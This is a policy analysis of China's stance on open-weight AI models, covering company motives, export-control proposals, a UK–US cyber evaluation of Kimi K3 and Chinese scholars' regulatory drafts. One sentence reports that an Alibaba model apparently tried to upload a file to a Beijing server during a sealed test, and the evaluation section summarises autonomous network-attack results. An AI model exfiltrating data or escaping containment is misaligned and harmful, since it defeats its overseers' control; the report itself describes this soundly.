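Beijing has probably allowed open-weight releases because they win users and goodwill for China abroad, and because nobody has publicly traced a disaster to a Chinese model. The companies publish weights mainly for business reasons, and some have stopped when withholding them made more business sense. Analysts also cite China's shortage of computing power, its young chip industry and its wish not to depend on foreign suppliers, but these explain less.

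### Scarce computing power

According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States and is two years behind as a result. Publishing weights can make up for some of this shortage, because Chinese labs learn from each other's releases and use less computing power repeating the same work. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from an Indian think tank, quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, comparing this to a study group.

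Publishing a model may also save its developer chips, because people who download it run it on their own, whereas every question to a hosted chatbot uses the developer's. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users and train the next model at the same time.

Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that companies release open-weight models because they lack chips. They point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies, which could be used to run models because that doesn't require chips as advanced as training does. They also argue that if a shortage were the cause, only companies with few chips would release open-weight models, yet Alibaba, which has the most chips, has released more than anyone.

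That argument has become weaker since August. Alibaba's newest flagship is closed, as are ByteDance's Doubao models, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips and have kept publishing. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, because it is a start-up and has also closed a model. Large companies can also sell access through their cloud services, which is a good reason to keep a model closed however many chips they own. The shortage probably influences start-ups, but its effect is hard to separate from that of what else a company has to sell.

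### Chips, factories and independence

Published weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model without asking its developer. They need the help because, Liang estimates, matching one Nvidia chip takes four from Huawei. Baidu uses its own software to connect its own models and chips, which can lower its costs and attract developers, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

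Open weights also make users independent of foreign companies. A ministry that has the weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no foreign company can cut it off. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. Open models benefit manufacturing too, according to *Two Loops* (2026), Ngor Luong's staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Chinese companies use the models in factories and robots, which produce specialised data that can improve later models.

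China could get nearly all of these benefits by sharing weights only at home. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights under a contract, and Alibaba could install a closed model on a ministry's own machines. Chinese factories would produce the same data whether or not foreigners could download the model. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese legal scholars who worry that even a domestic supplier could cut off its customers, but Beijing has plenty of ways to stop a Chinese company from doing that to a ministry. Open release does spare thousands of small companies from negotiating for access. But chips, factories and independence alone give Beijing little reason to let foreigners have the weights.

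### Influence abroad

Chinese models found a large foreign audience in 2025, although the companies behind them spent far less than their American rivals.

| Measure | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, United States 15.8% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of new modified models on Hugging Face that were Chinese | September 2025 | 63% | Stanford HAI |
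| Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| AI spending by the largest technology companies | 2025 | United States at least $350 billion, China under $40 billion | Cheung and Wang |

China's lead in downloads was small, and one company's servers may download the same file many times. OpenRouter probably attracts developers looking for cheap models, so its users may favor Chinese ones more than most people do. But the figures all moved in the same direction, and an official could have used any of them to show that Chinese technology was spreading.

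Beijing has used the popularity of Chinese open models in its diplomacy. The World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, none of them Western, and promises developing countries training and access to AI. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He (2026) argues that the organisation gives China a permanent platform for spreading its open models and shaping global rules. Some Chinese scholars expect countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

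There is much less evidence for that last step. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but the programme can run the weights on its own servers without following any Chinese rules. Indian start-ups have switched to Chinese models to cut costs, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, and they may switch again if they find a lower price elsewhere.

Officials decided to encourage open-weight releases after companies had already succeeded with them, so foreign influence also can't explain how the releases began. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention, according to Stanford HAI. In March 2025 Li promised more support for applying large models, and the state planning agency said it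 would develop a system of open-source models, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*.

### What companies gain from publishing

Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading open model in 2026 costs around $200 million, so a company needs a good reason to give one away. Z.ai did it to become better known. It kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, said in a 2025 interview that a company has to "expand the cake first" and can earn money later through its API. He added that Americans wouldn't accept an API from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter their market.

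Customers who run the weights themselves don't have to send their data to China, but they may still have doubts about the models. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed-off test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that companies lagging behind were more likely to do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and he said open weights help the company find customers, such as a start-up that wants to build a legal assistant on the model. Yang may have decided that Moonshot was lagging behind. If so, the company might stop publishing once it caught up.

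Liang expects DeepSeek to keep publishing, possibly including its most advanced models. According to He, Liang argues that a rival who downloads the weights still can't run them as cheaply as DeepSeek can. Alibaba has a simpler reason to release its models, because developers who build on Qwen often rent its cloud servers. Its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of that came from free models.

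Free models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Webster suggests that this might appeal to Beijing as an answer to American chip controls. A Chinese official who shared that view would only have to leave Chinese AI companies alone.

### Closing a model for commercial reasons

Alibaba has repeatedly withheld the weights of its best models without any known order from the state. From January 2025 until the summer of 2026, it sold access to its "Max" models but did not release their weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In spring 2026 it also withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, audio, images and video, although it had released those of the previous version. Alibaba Cloud said this was because developers rarely downloaded the Omni models, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported.

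Z.ai announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, at about the same time. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, attributed both companies' decisions to the need to make money. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* points out that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool, which suggests that it cared more about revenue than about gaining users.

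Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and, like Moonshot, asked other companies that host its model for a share of their revenue. But when it launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026, it did not release the weights. Customers pay $1.50 per million tokens they send and $4.50 per million they receive. Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

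Alibaba's wish to sell access is enough to explain why it didn't publish Qwen4-Max's weights. The timing could look suspicious, because MOFCOM's consultation on export controls had closed the day before and the model is over the proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters, but the proposal would still let Alibaba publish the weights with an automatic licence. Alibaba had also been withholding the weights of its best models since long before the ministry's talks. Officials could still have made a private request that left no public trace.

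### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster thinks the Party is unlikely to act once dissidents start using open models, although foreign observers often suppose it will. A dissident who wanted to reach many people would have to use Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they write. Some political restrictions are also built into the models' weights, and few dissidents could afford the hardware to run the most capable models.

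His argument is weakest on hardware, since a small model on an ordinary computer can write a good leaflet. The hard part for Chinese dissidents, though, has always been distributing leaflets without getting caught, and a language model doesn't help much with that.

Webster considers a cyber incident a more plausible trigger. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a catastrophe, Chinese systems might be damaged, and other countries might blame China as they did over Covid. But he doubts that a high score on a hacking test would be enough to alarm officials, because China was already vulnerable to the United States and other attackers would need skilled people and a lot of computing power as well as the model.

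A biological or chemical demonstration could also change officials' minds, even if it took place safely in a laboratory. They would still have options short of a ban, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed data that would improve the model's attack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Leaving material out protects open-weight models better than training refusals, because users can train refusals away.

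Officials may also think they have time. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would therefore probably run into new dangers first, and Beijing could stop Chinese releases before the same thing happened in China. This plan is reasonable while the gap lasts, but it depends on the Americans noticing a danger before a Chinese model with the same ability is released.

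The plan also gets weaker as Chinese models improve. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might come to agree with the United States that models like Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile near the frontier. It adds that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities, so they might approve a model they should have stopped.

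He expects Beijing to become more protective for a different reason. Giving models away helps China find users and allies while it is catching up, but a country in the lead has more to lose from sharing. Officials might then restrict releases to protect valuable technology, even if they thought the models were harmless.

### How dangerous is Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 is a useful test of whether the cyber risk is already real, because two governments examined it just before Moonshot published the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

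They first used ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerability, tries to turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for the stages it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24%.

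In the other test, the institutes put the model inside a simulated company network with about 20 machines and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run any program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
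| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the top two |

K3 was clearly behind, but its one complete attack still matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. A single success is too little evidence for a precise estimate, and the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was designed with a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

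K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes had to switch off safeguards that the companies keep on for the public. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The comparison is limited because K3's hosting arrangements restricted the institutes to a small set of tests, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Washington also had an interest in showing that American models were ahead, since it was accusing Moonshot of copying them. But ExploitBench and K3's weights are both public, so anyone with enough hardware can check the ExploitBench result.

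A separate analysis by Britain's AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had narrowed in 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were both weaker at hacking than the best closed models. Chinese officials who read both reports could reasonably have concluded that K3 was safe enough to publish, but they could be much less confident about a model released a year later.

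### Forecasts of a crackdown

Webster recounts that since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, observers have been predicting that Beijing would force Chinese companies to close their models. The government made no public move to do so for 21 months. In July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed an open release as capable as K3.

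Webster thinks the predictions rested on a theory of how Chinese leaders see threats. Some people expected the Party to fear open models because it fears free speech, and others thought its leaders were starting to reason like cautious AI safety researchers. He compares both groups to American political scientists who kept asking why China hadn't become a democracy as it grew richer, when they might have learned more by studying how its politics worked.

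Alibaba decided on its own to close its best model, while MOFCOM wrote a proposal that would allow even the largest models to stay open. This differs from what many forecasters expected, which was a simple choice between open and closed made by the state. Predictions of a ban have so far been wrong.

The October proposal supports the view that Beijing's tolerance had conditions. Stanford HAI warned in December 2025 that a major incident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted more specifically that companies would need a licence to deploy models above some size or capability abroad, that smaller models would remain unrestricted, and that members of China's new AI organisation would get better access. The October proposal contains a version of each idea, though the *Financial Times* had already reported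 the ministry's talks, which must have made the forecast easier.

They got the date badly wrong. They expected restrictions from late 2028, after the industry had shrunk to a few large companies, foreign customers had come to depend on Chinese cloud services, and American prices had fallen so far that more free models would make little difference. By their own account, only the first of these changes was well under way. They seem to have understood the likely form of the controls better than the reasons for them, since MOFCOM acted before the other two had happened.

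A July column in Lawfare, an American publication on national security, predicted that hackers would use Chinese open models and embarrass the Party, leading to limits on "very capable models". MOFCOM did cite the use of AI to write malicious software as one reason for its proposal, AsiaOne reported. But no publicly known hacking scandal involving a Chinese model led to the draft, and the draft's automatic licence includes no safety test. The prediction could still prove right, but it is hard to disprove because the column said only that regulators would act "eventually".

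He's argument about protecting technology fits the draft best. Chinese analysts told Global Times in October that China used to import technology and now also exports it, so it must keep core technologies from leaking. By that reasoning, officials could tighten the rules because Chinese models had become more valuable, even if no accident had occurred.

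## What do Chinese researchers recommend on open release?

Most Chinese researchers who have written about open release want it to continue, with special rules for the most capable or dangerous models, but they disagree about how strict those rules should be. The two best-known drafts of an AI law in 2024 did more to protect open-source developers than to restrain them. By 2026, at least two scholars wanted to stop companies from publishing some models.

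### Lawyers and scientists

Most of the detailed proposals come from legal scholars. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Model Law, studies internet law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led a competing draft and sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Zhang Huibin teaches law in Chongqing, and Chen Bing is at Nankai University in Tianjin. Huang Li wrote about open models as part of a large project paid for by the state's social science fund.

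Several of these scholars have ties to the government. Cheng Ying, who worked on Zhang Linghan's draft, is an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry. The Model Law's drafters included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). In the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*, the drafters described "constant communication" with regulators.

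The Model Law also appears to have a link to industry. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) lists 30 creators, including a Fu Hongyu. Alibaba's head of AI governance research has the same name and is probably the same person. If so, an employee of one of the world's largest publishers of open weights helped write the text. That wouldn't make its proposals wrong, but it would mean the text isn't purely academic work.

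Most of the scientists work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is separate from Zhou's academy, or at universities such as Tsinghua. They write more about the benefits of open models for research and industry, or about the dangers of advanced AI in general, than about the rules a developer should follow before publishing weights.

### The Model Law's incentives and negative list

Zhou's group added most of its open-source provisions in version 2.0, which it presented in April 2024 at a conference that his academy hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The drafters explained the main ones to the European Chinese Law Research Hub:

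- Article 21 encourages governments and state-owned companies to buy open-source AI products that meet national standards.
- Article 22 lets the State Council create tax breaks for open-source AI.
- Article 59 tells the national AI regulator to write compliance guidelines for open-source developers.
- Article 71 reduces their legal liability.

Article 71 makes it easier for developers to avoid liability when they publish part of an AI system than when they publish a complete model. Suppose a developer publishes code that turns speech into text, and a hospital builds it into a system that later harms a patient. The developer would not be liable if it had clearly disclosed what the code does and its security risks. A developer that published a complete model could reduce or escape liability only by proving that it had a strict enough governance system and had taken the relevant safety measures.

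The Model Law would still let a regulator control dangerous models, as Zhou explained in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by legal scholars in Beihang University's social science journal. The regulator would keep a "negative list" of sensitive kinds of AI, and anyone would need a permit before developing or providing AI on that list. Providers of AI outside the list would not need a permit, but would have to file with the regulator once they had enough users. Pure research and development outside the list would require neither a permit nor a filing.

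Zhou's group chose a list because it feared that unclear risk grades would leave companies unsure of their duties and raise their costs. Cheung and Wang count Zhou among the scholars who favour tiered regulation. His scheme does have tiers, but in his essay he also warns about the usual way of drawing them.

The scheme fits hosted services better than published weights. Moonshot can count its chatbot's users but not the users of a model that others have downloaded, so it wouldn't know when it had to file. The regulator would also decide what to list partly by how much damage would follow if someone stole or tampered with the AI. Theft is a serious concern for closed models, but not for published weights, which anyone can download. The drafters' other test, the harm from illegal use, suits open models much better.

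As its drafters describe it, the Model Law does not exempt open-source models from its negative list, so a listed model would need a permit even if its developer planned to give it away. The law's effect on open release therefore depends on which models are listed, and the drafters left that choice to a national AI agency that China doesn't have. Version 3.0, issued in June 2025, keeps the negative list and the open-source incentives and adds protection for whistleblowers.

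### Zhang Linghan's exemption for free models

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft law that scholars circulated in March 2024, went further in protecting open source. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether. Under Article 90, a developer that knew or should have known about an illegal product built on its model, and did nothing, would share liability for the damage, but there is an exception for open-source models.

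Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, gave two reasons for the exemption in the Beihang essays. Developers can hardly control what people do with a model after downloading it, he argued, and extra duties would damage an open-source community that China's AI industry needs. Zhang Linghan supported the exemption in her own essay. She called China a "leading chaser" in AI and wrote that "not developing is the greatest insecurity", a line she took from a newspaper report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders.

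The exemption conflicts with another part of the draft. Article 50 creates a class of "critical AI", which includes foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Their developers would have to assess risks at least once a year, set up a security department and prepare an emergency plan. If such a model caused harm, the provider would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault.

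If the draft became law unchanged, a developer could escape the strictest duties by giving away its most dangerous model. A company that sold access to a model through an API would have all the duties for critical AI, but the law wouldn't apply to a company that put the weights of an equally capable model online for free, even though it would have much less control over how people used the model. This gap mattered less in March 2024, when Chinese open models were far weaker than they are today.

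The draft does not define "free" or "open-source", so people would also argue about what those terms mean. Moonshot and Alibaba have published weights while asking companies that host their largest models for a share of revenue. A court might decide that such a model is not free, or that it is free for a student who downloads it but not for a company that hosts it.

In February 2025, a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement after users made images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without the rights holder's permission, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. The platform had adapted an open-source model for specific uses, served customers directly and profited from the images. The ruling is close to the view of Zhang's group that the company building the service should normally be liable. But the case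 was about cartoon images, and a court might be less forgiving to the developer of an open model that helped someone make a weapon.

Zhang Linghan returned to open source in a 2025 article with He Jiaxin on legal safeguards for "responsible innovation". Cheung and Wang cite it as an argument for tiered and classified regulation, which suggests a narrower position than exempting every free model, though her 2024 draft also called for graded supervision of AI in general. The word "responsible" was becoming popular in discussions of open source. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, ended with an initiative for "responsible open-source AI" and warned against assuming that the benefits of open source would come automatically.

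### Why weights are different from code

Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue in *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026) that the law has not caught up with what developers now publish. Traditional open-source software consists of definite instructions, whereas weights only make some outputs more probable than others. Zhang and Xu say that the legal character and licence terms of weight releases depart from the spirit of open source, so the term "open source" no longer fits them.

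One traditional reason to regulate open-source software lightly is that many people can inspect and repair it. This applies only partly to open weights, because people can test and retrain a model but can't read it. A programmer who finds a line of code that sends passwords to a stranger can delete it and show everyone the change. A model's knowledge of explosives is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can find all of it by reading them.

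The difference also creates a problem for Zhang Linghan's exemption. Article 19 of her group's draft encourages companies to open their "software source code, hardware designs, and application services", but doesn't mention weights. A strict regulator could conclude that most of China's famous open models are not open-source AI, because their developers don't release the training code and data.

Zhang and Xu want open release to continue, with the state turning open weights into cheap shared infrastructure for Chinese industry, backed by better laws, facilities and community rules. They also see an advantage over the United States. Cheung and Wang quote their view that Chinese models can spread abroad in a way American regulators find "hard to block", because American law treats uploaded weights as already published. Zhang Huibin calls the wider approach "using technology to carry rules".

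### Chen's three tiers and Huang's bans

Chen Bing presented his scheme at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the scheme would divide open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within a strictly controlled group.

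The scheme is easy to understand, but "strategic", "frontier" and "core" could all describe the same model. Officials would need a test to tell the categories apart, and the labels alone don't provide one. Chen's middle tier also combines two different worries. One is that foreign rivals will get valuable technology, which export controls can prevent even if the technology is harmless. The other is that a model has dangerous abilities, which a security assessment could look for even if the model has little commercial value. The October export draft addresses only the first worry, since it contains no safety test.

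Under the last tier, which is less strict than a ban, a company might still be able to give its weights to a few approved laboratories or government bodies. They could study the model and use it for defence, but each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

Huang Li's 2026 proposal is more specific about the danger. The government would keep a negative list of models that companies may not publish, whereas models on Zhou's negative list would need a permit. Cheung and Wang report that a model could go on Huang's list if people could use its weights to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or use its parameters to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

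Read literally, the second ground would cover almost every model that is good at programming, clearly including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, because a model that can find a mistake in a program can often find a security flaw. The ground makes more sense if it applies only to models that let attackers do much more than they could with tools they already have. The weapons ground needs a similar comparison with existing sources, since chemistry textbooks also contain information that a weapon-maker could use.

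Applying the proposals to one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, shows most clearly how they differ. The last column is a prediction based on each proposal's wording.

| Proposal | Ordinary open model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan's group, 2024 | Outside the law if free | Outside the law, unless charging hosts means that it isn't free |
| Model Law 2.0, 2024 | Incentives and reduced liability | Permit needed if the regulator had listed it |
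| Chen Bing, 2026 | Filing | Probably export control and a security assessment |
| Huang Li, 2026 | Not on the list | Banned on a literal reading, because it could help find vulnerabilities |

The later proposals are stricter, which suggests that legal opinion has become stricter as models have improved. But they come from different people, so they are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Cheung and Wang also had only a few scholars to describe, and an analyst is most likely to notice those with striking proposals.

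### What the scientists want

After DeepSeek's success, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences focused mainly on how to build on it. The academy's Bulletin published a special issue on open source in 2025, in which Long Yuntao and colleagues proposed ways to build a national open-source AI ecosystem (*关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议*, 2025). According to Kotasthane and colleagues, Wu Yanjun of the academy's software institute summed up DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for limited hardware, winning users through open source and putting the ecosystem first. Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong took a more balanced view in *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (2025), setting out the strengths and weaknesses of both open and closed models.

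Other writers want much more openness. *人工智能模型与开源* (2025) calls in its abstract for large language models to become open infrastructure that the whole world maintains together. Most of this work treats open source as a question of progress and cooperation, so it gives officials little help in deciding when a release would be too dangerous.

China's best-known voices on extreme AI risk include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue also chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. In May 2023, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement doesn't mention open weights.

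In May 2024, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue took a position with clearer consequences for open release. In a *Science* article on extreme AI risks, they argued with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for foreign states. A company can't protect a model's weights from foreign spies if it puts them online, so anyone who accepts the security recommendation should oppose publishing such a model, at least until better protections exist.

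This is still poor evidence of what these scientists would say about Kimi K3. The recommendation concerns future systems far more capable than the models of 2024, and a person can support it while welcoming every open release so far. The scientists also had access to the foreign debate on the subject. Bit Wise points out in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with Western figures such as Sam Altman and Bengio.

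The abstract of *颠覆性技术开源模式的伦理治理挑战* (2025) addresses open release more directly. It compares AI with synthetic biology, a field where scientists have argued for years about whether to publish dangerous genetic sequences, and warns that open source spreads knowledge that can be used for good or harm. It argues that rules aimed at individual researchers work badly when a project has contributors everywhere. It proposes shared governance, risk grades that change over time and international agreement on ethics.

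Gu Lingyun of Peking University's school of intelligence science argued both for and against open release at Chen's roundtable. Cheung and Wang report that he called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", since they free ministries from dependence on foreign closed models. But he worried that after people modify and share a model, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where it went.

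Some scholars think the discussion of risk has gone too far. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue wrote in the Beihang essays in May 2024 that risk prevention had become the standard approach to AI law. They thought the risks had become stable and familiar, and that new systems such as Sora and Claude had not had effects far beyond what legislators imagined. Two years later, Chinese officials were reportedly alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer systems, so this judgement now looks wrong about hacking. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), a June essay in a Hong Kong journal, makes a more lasting criticism, warning that "risk anxiety" leads people to lump different kinds of AI together and demand early, strict rules for all of them. This supports distinguishing between models, which even Huang's list tries to do.

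Chinese researchers also often use "risk" to mean something less dramatic than weapons. The abstract of *中国开源人工智能大模型对弥合全球数字鸿沟的贡献及风险应对* (2026) praises Chinese open models for narrowing the global digital divide, and the risks it names are conflicts over data, intellectual property and incompatible national rules. The number of Chinese articles on the "risks of open-source models" is therefore a misleading measure of how many authors fear a catastrophe.

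### The case for limits, step by step

The argument for stopping some releases needs all of these claims to be true:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Some models would let people do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise.
3. Enough of those people could run the model.
4. The harm would be greater than the benefits, including the benefits to defenders.
5. Officials could identify such a model before its developer published it.

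Researchers on both sides accept the first claim but draw different conclusions from it. Gu sees it as a reason to worry about release, while Han argues that developers should be spared liability because they can't prevent what they can't control. These positions are compatible, because Han is discussing liability after release and the case for limits concerns checks before it. A law could require developers to test their models before publication and then protect those who tested honestly from lawsuits.

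The first claim also implies that allowing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than holding back a harmless one. If officials delay a harmless model by three months, users get it three months late, but officials can't later correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. Delays also add up, though, and a start-up that depends on attention from developers might not survive several of them.

#### Can criminals run the largest models?

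The strongest reply to the third claim is the Zhipu engineer's point that few people have enough computing power. The engineer also told Cheung and Wang that the United States has enough but already has stronger models, so publishing Chinese weights gives it little new power over China. This is a good argument about threats from other governments but a less convincing one about criminals.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is compressed to half a byte, as is common for large models, the file is about 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which are widely available for rent, could hold it, and three servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the calculations. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, those 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or roughly $1,700 a day. Serving millions of customers would cost far more, but a ransomware gang needs only one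 copy. It could also use a copy hosted by someone else if that host didn't check its customers carefully.

Computing power matters most for attacks that need a lot of work from the model, such as searching thousands of companies' networks for a way in. Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon might need only a few dozen answers. So the shortage of hardware offers some protection against mass hacking but very little against Huang's weapons cases. That protection also shrinks over time, because smaller models keep gaining abilities that once required the largest ones.

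#### Do defenders benefit as much as attackers?

Supporters of open weights can answer the fourth claim by arguing that open weights help defenders. A bank could use a downloaded model to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. Government security teams could train the model further on classified data. Independent researchers could look for hidden faults in the model itself.

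Although defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems, they have to repair a flaw on every machine that has it, which can take months in a hospital with old equipment, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Officials could reduce this problem by giving defenders a model some weeks before everyone else. Chen's idea of opening sensitive technology within a controlled group would allow that.

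The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because teaching more people how to make a virus more infectious doesn't produce a vaccine any sooner. Huang's two kinds of danger therefore deserve different treatment. A ban on publishing is easier to defend for a model that gives real help with biological or chemical weapons than for one that finds software flaws, because the ability to find flaws is also one of the best tools for fixing them.

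#### Can rules keep up with the models?

The fifth claim may be the hardest to satisfy, because categories clear enough to avoid the vagueness Zhou feared in his essay go out of date. Cheng Ying unintentionally gave an example in the same collection. She wanted Chinese law to concentrate on a few areas, and pointed to an American order whose disclosure duties, in her description, applied only to models more capable than GPT-4. That was a high threshold in May 2024, but a Chinese rule based on it would now cover many ordinary models, including some that run on a desktop computer.

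Article 61 of Zhang and colleagues' draft requires officials to keep adjusting the grades as technology develops. This would keep the rules current, but the grades might change while a company is training a model. Huang's approach would go out of date more slowly because it depends on what a model helps people do. However, someone has to run difficult tests before each release to find that out. A developer that expects a ban if it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to test thoroughly.

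Opponents of limits also argue that holding back a model achieves little if somebody else will soon publish one just as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that "moats created by closed source are temporary". He meant that closed companies can't keep competitors from catching up, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. This argument is weaker for Chinese developers than for most others, because they publish many of the strongest open models. If they all held back, equally good open models might not appear elsewhere for a while.

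### Where they agree, and what is hard to publish

None of these scholars proposes a general ban on open release. They broadly agree that the state should encourage ordinary open models, and several want companies that build products on them to take most of the responsibility for those products. Even Chen, who would keep some technology closed, asks only for filing at the lowest level of his scale. They disagree mainly about the few most advanced models, and this disagreement has become more urgent because Chinese companies can now build them.

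Researchers can evidently criticise existing rules in print. Although her institute belongs to a ministry, Cheng reported in the Beihang essays that companies struggled with overlapping reviews of their models, and she called for exempting open-source models from legal liability. Scholars can also discuss misuse by the authorities, at least in general terms. Yang Jianjun, a law professor in Xi'an, wrote in the same collection that the law should restrain the use of AI in law enforcement and prevent systems that give people social scores.

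Other arguments would probably be much harder to publish. A foreign civil-liberties group might support open weights because users can train away a model's political restrictions, but a Chinese law professor who made that case would be praising a way around censorship. Since Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, a scholar who thinks China should stop publishing weights altogether would also have to contradict him or explain away his words. Outsiders can't tell how many people hold either view.

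Chinese researchers say very little about military use. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Han explained that the military could not report to civilian AI regulators. Yet soldiers can download open models as easily as anyone else. China's release policy could depend heavily on whether its military wants the best models published or kept secret, but legal scholars have almost no way to find out which it prefers.

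## By what routes does expert advice reach policymakers?

Officials probably request most of the expert advice that shapes Chinese AI rules. They commission studies, invite scholars to help with drafts and consult companies. Researchers can also publish model laws, comment on drafts or talk to journalists, but they then need an official to take up the idea. There is good evidence that outsiders changed several rules on online AI services, but much less that they changed any rule on publishing model weights.

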